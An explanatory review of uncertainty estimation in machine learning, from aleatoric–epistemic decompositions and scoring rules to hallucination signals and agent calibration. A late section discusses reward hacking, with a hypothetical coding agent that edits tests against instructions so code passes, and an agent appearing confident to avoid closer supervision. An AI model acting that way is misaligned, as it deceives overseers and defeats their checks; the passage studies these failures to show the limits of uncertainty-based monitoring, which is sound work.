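Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, extend the approach and make room for bias. They ask how large a loss the true probabilities would incur if outcomes occurred as the models predict, and they split the average into three parts:

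$$\text{expected subjective risk} = \text{bias} + \text{epistemic} + \text{aleatoric}.$$

The last two terms are the same as those of the entropy formula with a logarithmic loss, and the same as those of label-wise variance with squared error. The split also depends on what the developers deploy. Disagreement between ensemble members counts as epistemic if the developers will pick one member at random, but it is part of the aleatoric term if they will use the average prediction. The 0.53 bits of the first ensemble in the table are therefore epistemic only under the first plan.

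The bias term captures the error in the two wrong models. Suppose both give the disease a probability of 99% when the true probability is 1%. The aleatoric part is then 0.08 bits, the epistemic part is zero, and the bias is about 6.5 bits. Alamri and colleagues can compute the first two from the models alone. The bias depends on the true probabilities, so developers can estimate it only by comparing predictions with patients' outcomes.

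## How can an uncertainty estimate be checked?

Developers can check a model's calibration by comparing its predictions with what happens to patients. They can't check an estimate of epistemic uncertainty this way, because nobody observes the correct value for each patient. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) describes the same difficulty in physics, where researchers can check whether a new observation falls inside a predicted interval but can't observe the true parameters.

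Suppose one coin is fair and another is a trick coin with either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and nobody has looked at it. The right forecast for the next toss is 50% heads for both coins. But the uncertainty about the fair coin is all aleatoric, while the uncertainty about the trick coin is all epistemic, because looking at the coin would remove it. The correct second-order distribution $Q$ puts all its weight on $\theta = 0.5$ for the fair coin, and half on 0 and half on 1 for the trick coin. Tossing 1,000 fair coins once each gives about 500 heads, and so does tossing 1,000 trick coins, so single tosses can't show which $Q$ is right.

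### Why a loss function cannot reward honesty about ignorance

Ordinary probabilities can be scored so that forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and her loss is the squared difference between the probability she states and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry). Her expected loss is 0.21 if she states 0.7, but 0.25 if she exaggerates and states 0.9. Any number other than 0.7 increases her expected loss. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Squared error and logarithmic loss are both strictly proper, which is why minimising them on enough data tends to produce good probabilities.

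Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any loss does the same for second-order distributions. Suppose a learner believes $Q$, whose average is $\bar\theta$, but states $\hat Q$. After an outcome $y$, it receives the loss $L(\hat Q, y)$. By its own beliefs, its expected loss is

$$\bar\theta\, L(\hat Q, 1) + (1-\bar\theta)\, L(\hat Q, 0).$$

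This formula depends on the belief $Q$ only through its average, which is 0.5 for both the fair coin and the trick coin. Any given statement therefore has the same expected loss for both coins, so no loss can make "exactly 0.5" the single best statement about the fair coin and "either 0 or 1" the single best statement about the trick coin.

Some common losses reward incorrect uncertainty estimates. Evidential deep learning trains a single network to output $Q$ directly, and the simplest loss for this averages the squared error over $\hat Q$. An accurate description of the trick coin then has an expected loss of 0.5, while the false claim that the coin is fair has an expected loss of 0.25. To counter this, developers add a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution. The network still minimizes its loss by understating epistemic uncertainty if the penalty is too weak, and by overstating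 it if the penalty is too strong.

Bengs and colleagues also claim a stronger result, that under certain conditions honesty is not even among the best statements. They acknowledge that their conditions don't cover every possible loss. One condition also appears too broad. For yes-or-no outcomes, squared error applied to the average of $\hat Q$ satisfies it, yet under that loss honesty ties for best with every other statement that has the same average. But such a loss does not depend on the spread of $\hat Q$, so it doesn't help in learning epistemic uncertainty.

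They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to start from a Bayesian prior, which influences the learner's final uncertainty. The alternative would be to score $\hat Q$ against observed probabilities instead of outcomes, but they consider such data impossible to obtain even in principle.

### Tasks that stand in for the missing answer

Researchers usually test uncertainty estimates on tasks that have a known answer. The appropriate task depends on how one defines epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) show how far the definitions diverge in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*. The dispute over the entropy formula was about whether a case like the trick coin has a lot of epistemic uncertainty or very little. Other researchers define it as distance from the training data, so for them the answer depends on how many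 similar coins the learner has seen.

The most common test is whether an estimator can detect unfamiliar inputs. Testers mix ordinary images with altered ones, or with images of new classes, and check whether the altered or new ones receive higher uncertainty. An estimator can do well on this test by detecting blur that doesn't affect the model's predictions. It can also do well while failing to flag familiar cases where the model lacks information, such as the IBM employees whose retention contracts were about to run out.

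Predicting the model's errors is closer to what a hospital cares about. But a model that correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will still be wrong about half of the tosses, so this task rewards estimates of total uncertainty. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proves a related result for yes-or-no outcomes. If we group cases by their entire second-order prediction, and the average prediction in every group matches the observed frequency, then the spread of $Q$ carries no information about the outcome beyond what the average gives. So if an epistemic estimate improves error prediction beyond the average, the averages must be miscalibrated in some groups. Detecting this miscalibration is useful, but it doesn't confirm that the estimate measures ignorance.

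Another task is choosing which data to label next. Testers label the examples with the highest epistemic uncertainty, retrain the model, and measure how much it improves. Success is weak evidence for the estimate, as the results for mutual information showed. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that mutual information is not the best choice even for this task if the goal is better predictions, because it favours data that are informative about the model's parameters, and different parameters can give the same predictions.

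Testers check the aleatoric part of an estimate by asking several people to label the same input and using their disagreement as the true value. This assumes that people disagree because the input is ambiguous. But two doctors may disagree about an X-ray because one is less experienced, or agree because both learned the same mistaken rule.

Simulations avoid these problems because the testers know the true probabilities. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) simulated a yes-or-no outcome whose probability changed slowly for some inputs and quickly for others. Even with a large training set, an ensemble and a Gaussian process (a standard Bayesian method) failed to learn part of the probability curve and gave low uncertainty there. An evidential network gave high uncertainty in a region that it had learned well. These failures are strong evidence against these three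 estimators, but passing such a test is weaker evidence in an estimator's favour, because a simulation contains only mechanisms that its designer thought of.

### The 2024 benchmark and later results

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 19 methods on 13 tasks, using CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. They built all the ImageNet methods on the same type of network and trained each with five random seeds, so that differences in performance would come from the methods.

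Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution, which the entropy formula can split into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. A rank correlation of 1 means that both parts put the images in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

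Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so models know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45, using a related formula that compares epistemic estimates with annotators' disagreement. Most of the overlap therefore seems to come from the estimates rather than the images.

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested how well each method detected corrupted images, using corruptions strong enough to cut accuracy by 27%. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training classes, did best. It was the only method they had trained on those corruptions at that strength, and its advantage disappeared when they made the corruptions one level stronger. A method based on a similar idea, but without this training, came last.

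Almost all methods' aleatoric estimates had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with annotators' disagreement. Most methods predicted errors about as well as an ordinary network with no special uncertainty method. Results on CIFAR-10 were a poor guide to results on ImageNet, because the methods ranked substantially differently on nine of the 13 tasks.

These were image classifiers trained on plenty of data, which leaves less epistemic uncertainty to find. But later work has found similar results. Kirchhof and colleagues cite observations by de Jong and colleagues, who reduced the amount of training data. In 2026 experiments by Christensen and colleagues, the aleatoric part often detected unfamiliar classes better than the epistemic part did.

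*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) reports better separation of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A concept bottleneck model first predicts attributes that people can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then uses them to predict the final label. In this version, five small networks, called prediction heads, share one language model, and the variance between their predictions is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A separate output, trained to predict how much annotators disagree, gives the aleatoric estimate.

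On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimate had a correlation of up to 0.785 with annotators' disagreement, compared with 0.356 for the best existing method. The epistemic estimate had a correlation of about 0.3 with prediction errors. On a dataset of emotions, the two estimates' correlations fell to about 0.2 and 0.1.

The correlation of 0.785 mostly shows that a model can learn to predict disagreement from examples of it. Without the separate output, the correlation fell to 0.356, no better than the best existing method. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the two estimates can't become the same because they come from different parameters, but different parameters can still learn the same thing. The main text doesn't give the correlation between the two estimates, which is needed for a comparison with the 2024 benchmark.

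Better evidence comes from dividing the restaurant reviews at the median of each estimate. These are the model's accuracies in the four groups:

| | Low aleatoric | High aleatoric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low epistemic | 78.8% | 85.7% |
| High epistemic | 56.6% | 65.3% |

Accuracy is about 20 points lower in both columns when epistemic uncertainty is high, but slightly higher when aleatoric uncertainty is high, so the two estimates track different things on this dataset. This doesn't refute the 2024 result, which was about splitting a single distribution with a formula. The finding suggests that developers who want two separate estimates need two separate sources of information.

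Mukherjee and colleagues also report that correcting the attributes with high aleatoric uncertainty improved accuracy far more than correcting those with high epistemic uncertainty. This result is hard to interpret for the restaurant reviews. The researchers describe replacing the top five attributes, but that dataset has only four, so either strategy would replace them all.

### Two tosses instead of one

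The two coins become easy to tell apart if we toss each coin twice:

| Result | Fair coins | Trick coins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two heads | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One of each | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two tails | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With 1,000 coins of one kind, we would see about 250 pairs of heads if they are fair and about 500 if they are trick coins. The tosses of any one coin are independent, so the probability of two heads is the average of $\theta^2$, and

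$$\operatorname{Var}(\theta) = P(\text{two heads}) - P(\text{heads})^2 .$$

This gives $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$ for the fair coins and $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$ for the trick coins. This difference is the epistemic part of the variance formula, computed here from data instead of from disagreement between models.

Johnson and colleagues turned this into a training method. They collect two independent answers for each input, for example from two annotators, and train a model to predict the first answer and then the second given the first. The first answer can help the model predict the second only if its original probabilities for that input were wrong. They call using the first answer this way "cheating", by analogy with a student who copies only when she doesn't know the answer.

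"Experts Don't Cheat: Learning What You Don't Know By Predicting Pairs" proves that a model is calibrated on pairs of independent answers to the same input exactly when it is second-order calibrated, meaning that among inputs the model can't tell apart, its stated average and variance match those of the true probabilities. Suppose a model can't distinguish two equally common types of patient, one that always has a disease and one that never does. Every member of an ensemble may then predict 50%, with no disagreement between them. But two independent and accurate tests of the same patient would always give the same result, which shows that the 50% reflects ignorance rather than chance.

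In a simulation, this method's uncertainty matched the true error even where the model had failed to learn the curve. Its variances were also reportedly better calibrated than those of existing methods on CIFAR-10 images labeled by many people, though the method's own developers ran both tests.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of labels per input. A model is higher-order calibrated if its stated $Q$ matches the actual mix of true probabilities among the inputs that receive that $Q$. Its aleatoric estimate is then correct on average over those inputs, for any data distribution. With $k$ labels per input, developers can approximate higher-order calibration with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. Two labels are enough if developers measure uncertainty by variance. More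 labels let them estimate $Q$ in finer detail, but the number of examples the paper's procedure needs grows like the number of classes to the power of $k$. For ten classes, going from two labels to four multiplies the number of examples by about 100.

None of this contradicts the algebra of Bengs and colleagues, which applies to a loss on a single outcome. They were right that nobody can observe the true probability for an input, but they underestimated how much can be learned about it from a second outcome for the same input.

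Hoarau's "epistemic calibration error" shows the limits of having only one label per case. It compares the variance of a model's predictions with their average squared distance from the observed frequency. If all cases in a group have the same second-order prediction, the variance cancels out, leaving the squared gap between the observed frequency and the average prediction. A model that judged every fair coin equally likely to be one that always lands heads or one that always lands tails would therefore get a perfect score. The test still detects some errors that ordinary calibration misses. Suppose a model predicts 70% for many cases, and the true frequency is 80% where its ensemble members agree and 60% where they disagree. If these groups are equally large, the overall frequency is 70%, so ordinary calibration misses the error, but Hoarau's test detects it.

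The main obstacle to using pairs is that many outcomes occur only once. As Ahdritz and colleagues point out, a patient's health outcome can't be repeated. A second doctor can give another opinion on the X-ray, but the model then learns about doctors' opinions, and the doctors may make the same error. The opinions also have to be independent. If the second doctor has read the first one's notes, the two will agree too often, and an ambiguous X-ray will seem to have one clear reading. Serious accidents are especially hard to check this way, since nobody can recreate the same conditions to see whether the accident happens again.

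### What a check for safety would add

The usual tests of error prediction count every error equally. Suppose a diagnostic model makes 100 errors, of which 95 are unnecessary treatments with a harm of 1 each and five are missed diseases with a harm of 20 each. One estimator flags 90 of the unnecessary treatments and none of the missed diseases. Another flags 55 of the unnecessary treatments and all five missed diseases. If both raise the same number of false alarms and doctors correct every flagged error, the first estimator catches 30 more errors, but the second prevents a total harm of 155, compared with 90 for the first.

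| | Errors flagged | Harm remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First estimator | 90 | 105 |
| Second estimator | 60 | 40 |

A test that counts errors would rank the first estimator far ahead, even though that estimator leaves more than twice as much harm. Weighting the errors requires people to agree on how bad each one is.

A safety check would also need distribution shifts that the estimator's designers did not choose. The Mahalanobis result shows that an advantage can disappear when the test corruptions differ slightly from those used in training. Haußmann and colleagues note that most methods are calibrated only if new data come from the same distribution as the training data, and that the size of a shift is typically unobservable. Pairs of labels don't solve this, because pairs from one hospital are weak evidence about patients at another. An outside group could choose the shifts after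 the developers have fixed the estimator and its thresholds. This would make the test fairer, but it would still cover only shifts that somebody had thought of or already had data on.

The benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues tests most of its methods on corruptions they weren't trained on, at several levels of severity. On ImageNet, most methods still ranked likely errors almost as well under the strongest corruptions, when accuracy had fallen below 25%. On CIFAR-10, their performance declined along with accuracy. But the corruptions come from a public list of artificial changes to images, and the scores don't weight errors by harm. Hoarau's tests and those of Mukherjee and colleagues don't weight errors by harm either, and neither includes shifts chosen by an outside group. Specialised benchmarks for medicine or driving may have one or both of these features.

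## What changes with language models and agents?

A classifier picks a label from a fixed list, so developers can read its uncertainty from the probabilities it gives the labels. A language model writes free text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and can word the same answer in many ways. Developers also usually deploy a single language model rather than an ensemble, so the entropy formula has no disagreement to measure. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that all of the model's uncertainty then counts as aleatoric, even if it comes from missing knowledge. Researchers therefore look for other signs that a language model doesn't know something.

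### Signals in generated text

One sign of a language model's uncertainty is the probability it gives each token it writes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, but this number depends on wording as well as knowledge. Suppose a model is certain that the capital of France is Paris, and writes "Paris" half of the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time, and a full sentence 20% of the time. Its most likely answer has a probability of only 50%, although all three mean the same thing. Developers also need access to the token probabilities, which many companies don't consistently provide for their most capable models.

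Stated confidence avoids the access problem because the user only has to ask the model how sure it is. A 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, cited by Lin and colleagues, found that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions when suitably prompted. It also found that training on human feedback could make the models' reports more overconfident. A stated confidence is generated text, so it may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

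A probe is a small classifier that developers train on a model's internal activations, for example to predict whether an answer is correct. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Binder and colleagues' finding that these activations can carry information about correctness even when the output is overconfident. Slobodkin and colleagues found signs that models encode whether a question is answerable even when they invent an answer. Probes are therefore promising, but training one requires access to the model's internals and usually labelled examples, and the probe may not work on questions unlike those it was trained on.

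The fourth signal, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used it to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) gives, one asks the same question $K$ times and uses a second model to group the answers. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If a fraction $p_k$ of the answers falls in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

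$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k .$$

Suppose ten answers fall into three meanings, with seven answers in one group, two in another and one in the last. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}.$$

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. The highest possible value for ten answers is $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, when all ten mean different things.

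If all ten answers give the same wrong date, there is one group with $p_1 = 1$, so the semantic entropy is zero. Ensembles fail in the same way when all their members make the same mistake. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when a model's answers to a question all agreed, they were wrong nearly half the time.

Rephrasing the question removes some of these errors, but others recur however it is phrased. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls the recurring ones confabulations. Confusingly, the work on semantic entropy uses that word for the errors that vary, which are the ones it can detect. If rephrasing a question produces the right answer, the model had the knowledge but failed to use it. Asking ten different versions of a question could therefore catch some errors that asking one version ten times would miss.

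*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty estimators on trivia questions, school mathematics and programming, using five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. Two methods that compare several sampled answers did best overall, although the results depended on the task and on whether the models reasoned before answering. Larger models received lower uncertainty estimates, as larger image classifiers do. This could mean that larger models have learned more or that they repeat their mistakes more consistently.

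### Questions with several right answers

Suppose we ask a model ten times to name a French city, and it answers Paris four times, Lyon three times and Marseille three times. The semantic entropy is 1.09 nats, higher than in the 7–2–1 example, but every answer is right. An estimator that treats variation as a sign of ignorance will flag this question.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) state their conclusion in their title, *The illusion of certainty: Uncertainty quantification for LLMs fails under ambiguity*. As with the fair coin and the trick coin, the amount of variation in a model's answers doesn't show whether the question allows several answers or the model doesn't know the only right one.

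*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that when questions had several valid answers, models' correct answers received higher uncertainty scores and became harder to distinguish from wrong ones. When questions were underspecified, the scores were misleadingly low. For example, a model asked who won "the championship" in 2024 may answer about the same sport every time, so its answers agree even though the user did not specify which championship. Stated confidence revealed this ambiguity better for some models, which suggests that a capable model can detect that a question is incomplete and still answer it.

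One possible remedy is to sample interpretations of the question instead of answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that answers mix the question's ambiguity with the model's knowledge, and reports that measuring interpretations directly detects ambiguity better and takes less compute. Separating the two seems right, since a question can have five readings even if the model can answer all of them correctly. But the method still relies on a model to generate the readings, and will underestimate the ambiguity if the model omits one.

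### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) ask why models give false answers instead of responding "I don't know". They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Part of their explanation concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions, even if the text contains no errors. These errors result from fitting the distribution of text well, which includes being calibrated in a certain sense. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would fit the text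 very poorly.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this goal, because they give one point for a correct answer and zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, while admitting ignorance scores zero. With a penalty $c$ for errors, an answer that is right with probability $p$ has an expected score of

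$$p - c(1-p),$$

which is positive only if $p > c/(1+c)$. If the penalty is 3, guessing pays only above 75% confidence, and the 10% guess has an expected score of −2.6. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (multiple-choice questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs). Nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The paper argues that a separate test for hallucinations would do little as long as developers mainly compete on these benchmarks. It recommends instead adding a penalty for wrong answers to existing tests and stating it in the instructions, so that the model knows how confident it has to be to answer. Developers could then check whether the model's accuracy and error rate change appropriately as the required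 confidence changes.

The algebra shows what a model that maximises its score would do, but not how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from grading. Measuring that would require training similar models under different penalties. Still, the proposal addresses an extreme case of the mismatch between loss and harm, since right-or-wrong grading gives a dangerous falsehood and an honest "I don't know" the same score. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the application and the user.

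### Fifty steps instead of one answer

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, for example by searching files, running programs or sending messages. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, 50 steps in a row succeed with probability

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61 .$$

The 61% depends heavily on errors being independent. With the same 99% success rate per step, the share of runs without an error can be anywhere from 50% to 99%. It is 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, and 50% if no run contains more than one error.

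Errors are rarely independent, because each step builds on the results of earlier ones. An agent that misreads an account number will look up the wrong record and probably change it too. These errors cluster in the same runs, so more runs are error-free than we would expect from multiplying the success rates of each step.

Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has to complete chores within 50 steps. They counted a step as correct if it didn't increase the number of steps an expert planner would need to finish. When they multiplied Qwen3.5-9B's success rates for the first 20 steps, they got a prediction that 49.0% of runs would have no wrong step, but the actual figure was 62.2%. Over all 50 steps, the prediction was 13.9% and the actual figure was 27.4%.

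Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can also be wrong in the opposite direction. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four questions and multiplied its confidences in the four answers. The average calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, compounded overconfidence had about ten times the effect of the correlation. For short chains like these, correcting the confidence in each step may therefore matter more than modelling how the steps depend on each other.

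The 61% figure also depends on the assumption that a single failed step ruins the whole task. Agents can often repeat a failed search or close a file they opened by mistake, but they can't unsend an email. Two runs with the same chance of an error can therefore carry very different risks.

### Asking and looking

Suppose a customer asks an agent to book a flight to Portland, which could mean the city in Oregon or the one in Maine. If the agent can only answer, no amount of training data will let it determine which one the customer means, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But if it can ask, one question will remove the uncertainty. Uncertainty that looks reducible can also turn out not to be, as when an agent looks up a fact and finds that the available records don't settle it.

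Kirchhof and colleagues conclude from such cases that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic doesn't suit language model agents. They propose three research directions instead. The first is to study uncertainty from underspecified requests, where the user has left out information or hasn't yet decided what the task is. The second is interactive learning, in which the agent asks questions to fill these gaps. The third is to have agents express uncertainty in words, by explaining which possibilities remain and what information would help. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that single numbers remain useful in some areas.

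Lin and colleagues still find the old distinction useful, because an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous and look something up when it lacks knowledge. The two positions are similar in that both require the agent to work out which action would reduce its uncertainty.

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, propose a general formula for a run of $T$ steps. If $U$ is entropy and each term is conditional on what came before, then

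$$U(\text{run}) = U(\text{request}) + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl[U(\text{action}_i) + U(\text{reply}_i)\bigr].$$

Oh and colleagues say that a good measure of uncertainty should be lower on average for runs that succeed than for runs that fail. Total uncertainty, summed over the agent's actions and the replies it gets from the user or from tools such as a database, doesn't always have this property. Suppose a customer asks for a flight to Portland without saying which of two Portlands they mean. If the agent picks one at random, its booking contributes 1 bit. If it asks first, the customer's reply contributes 1 bit and the booking contributes nothing. The total is the same, although the first agent books the wrong flight half the time and the second never does.

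Counting only the agent's own actions would distinguish the two runs. Oh and colleagues tested this kind of score on τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers. They averaged the uncertainty of an agent's actions over each run and checked how well the average identified failed runs. The last three columns below give the AUROC, which is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

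| Agent and domain | Success rate | Token probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

The correlation between the scores and success was statistically distinguishable from zero only for GPT-4.1 in telecom. The last row is weak evidence either way, because Kimi-K2.5 rarely failed there. None of these scores would help much in deciding which runs a person should inspect.

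Oh and colleagues identify four challenges that make agents harder than single answers:

- Every existing estimator has a serious drawback. Token probabilities are often unavailable, stated confidence tends to rise as an agent's record of its run grows, and repeated sampling is expensive. Ten samples at each of 50 steps would require 500 generations.
- Users and tools are sources of uncertainty too. When Oh and colleagues used the agent's model to estimate how predictable the customer's messages were, the results differed markedly from those of the model that had produced the messages.
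- Uncertainty can fall during a run as well as accumulate. In telecom, average uncertainty fell even more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones, so a falling score is not evidence that an agent has resolved its doubts.
- Few benchmarks show where a run went wrong. Of 44 that they surveyed, only four evaluate every turn.

Even when there is money for repeated sampling, an agent can't safely repeat a step that deletes a file or sends a message just to see whether it would do the same thing again.

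### Confidence during a run

Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers and ran new experiments. They sorted the papers by the source of the uncertainty, the method for estimating or using it, and the stage of an agent's work. They added three sources to the two classical ones: unreliable tools and environments, errors that accumulate over a run, and misplaced agreement between agents. There was almost no work on agents before 2024.

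Lin and colleagues had agents state at every step how likely they were to complete the task, then compared these forecasts with the results of the runs that had reached that step. They tested the agents on ALFWorld and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. On HotpotQA, each agent answered 300 questions, with at most six steps per question. The gaps below are the average forecast minus the actual success rate, so positive numbers indicate overconfidence.

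| Model and task | Success rate | Gap early in runs | Gap late in runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four were overconfident late in their runs. This is probably because easy tasks end early, so most of the runs that continue are likely to fail, and the agents don't lower their forecasts enough. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 77.1% of the HotpotQA runs it finished in three steps, but in only 13.3% of those that reached the six-step limit.

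The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are the most relevant to frontier models. Lin and colleagues ran it on 28 August 2026. It answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B, but its overall calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 compared with 0.125). Its late gap comes from only 13 forecasts, so the exact size means little. These results cover one model on one fairly short task and don't show how well frontier models are calibrated on long tasks.

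On ALFWorld, a simple step counter predicted failure better than the agents' own forecasts. For Qwen3.5-9B's runs, the counter's AUROC was 0.755, compared with 0.533 for the forecasts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.768 and 0.293, meaning its forecasts tended to be higher for runs that failed. But on HotpotQA, Gemini's forecasts beat the counter, which performed no better than chance on these short runs. So developers can't assume that a signal that works on one task will work on another.

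Correcting a forecast's average error doesn't help it distinguish good runs from bad. When Lin and colleagues recalibrated Llama's forecasts on ALFWorld, the correction made them nearly constant at about 11%, which was the overall success rate when each step counted once. The calibration error therefore fell below 0.001, but the AUROC was 0.498, about what random guessing would give, so the forecasts were useless for finding failures.

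The ALFWorld runs also show how little warning agents give before a mistake. The first wrong step came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way for Llama, and the models stated average confidence of 86% and 84%, respectively, in that step. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later recovered, meaning that the planner's remaining route became as short as it was before the error. But at most one in ten of the runs with an error succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps spent on recovery. A monitor that waits for an agent to express doubt may therefore act too late or not at all.

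### When the model is not uncertain

The failures described so far have been mistakes, but an agent can also do something harmful while knowing what it is doing, because it pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. In June 2025, Von Arx, Chan and Barnes of the research organisation METR published a post titled *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, for instance by changing a test instead of fixing the program.

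Suppose a coding agent is told not to edit the tests, but in 10 of 100 tasks it edits them and the program then passes. The agent predicted a 99% chance of passing each task and passed 99 of them, so its forecasts were well calibrated. If we sampled its plan ten times on one of those ten tasks, it might choose to edit the tests every time, giving a semantic entropy of zero. If developers inspect the ten tasks with the highest uncertainty, and uncertainty is unrelated to rule-breaking, they should expect to find only one of the ten violations, the same as if they picked ten tasks at random.

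Uncertainty signals can still sometimes help with disobedience. When an agent breaks a rule because its instructions were ambiguous, its plans may vary. Developers could also ask the agent how likely an action is to violate its instructions, but the answer is only useful if the agent reports honestly. Lin and colleagues warn that an agent whose training uses uncertainty as a signal may learn to report less uncertainty without resolving the cause. If high uncertainty also brings closer supervision, an agent trying to avoid supervision has a reason to appear confident.

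Probes might do better, because they don't depend on what the agent reports. But a probe that detects whether an answer is correct isn't designed to detect whether an action is permitted, and the edited tests do pass. Developers would have to train a different probe on examples of rule-breaking, so they would need to have recognised that kind of rule-breaking first. In the coding example, the agent isn't missing any information about what it is about to do. The uncertainty that matters is its developers' uncertainty, which none of the agent's confidence scores measure.

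## Can unforeseen hazards be found and removed in advance?

Developers can reduce their own uncertainty about a system before it causes harm. They can build it so that a particular hazard cannot take effect, or search for hazards and remove the ones they find.

### Excluding a hazard instead of estimating it

Inherently safe design removes a hazard, so nobody has to estimate how often it would cause harm. For machine learning, Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest using models that people can understand and only inputs that cause the outcome. Ordinary training requires neither. They accept that these restrictions may lower accuracy on the usual tests.

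The readable rules in IBM's resignation model came from C5.0, an algorithm that grows decision trees and can turn them into if-then rules. Once the team had spotted the retention contracts, they could exclude the pattern without estimating how much error it would later cause. But only a reader who knew that the contracts would end could see that the rule was dangerous.

Causality mattered to the project for a different reason. IBM wanted to keep employees, for example by raising their salaries, and a feature that predicts resignation without causing it doesn't show what would make them stay.

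Removing an input doesn't always remove its hazard. Varshney and Alemzadeh also studied loans for solar panels in rural India, where an applicant's surname strongly indicates religion and caste. Using the surname improved accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the decisions less fair. Dropping it would not guarantee fairness, because other inputs may carry the same information and the model may still sort applicants by caste.

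### Why test accuracy can't choose between models

Suppose that in one hospital's records, every X-ray of a patient with a certain disease shows both a shadow on the lung and a mark left by one particular scanner, and no other X-ray shows either. A model that relies on the shadow and a model that relies on the mark will score equally well on held-out records from that hospital. At a hospital with different scanners, only the model that relies on the shadow will work. Testing on more held-out records from the first hospital would not reveal this difference, because the shadow and the mark always appear together there.

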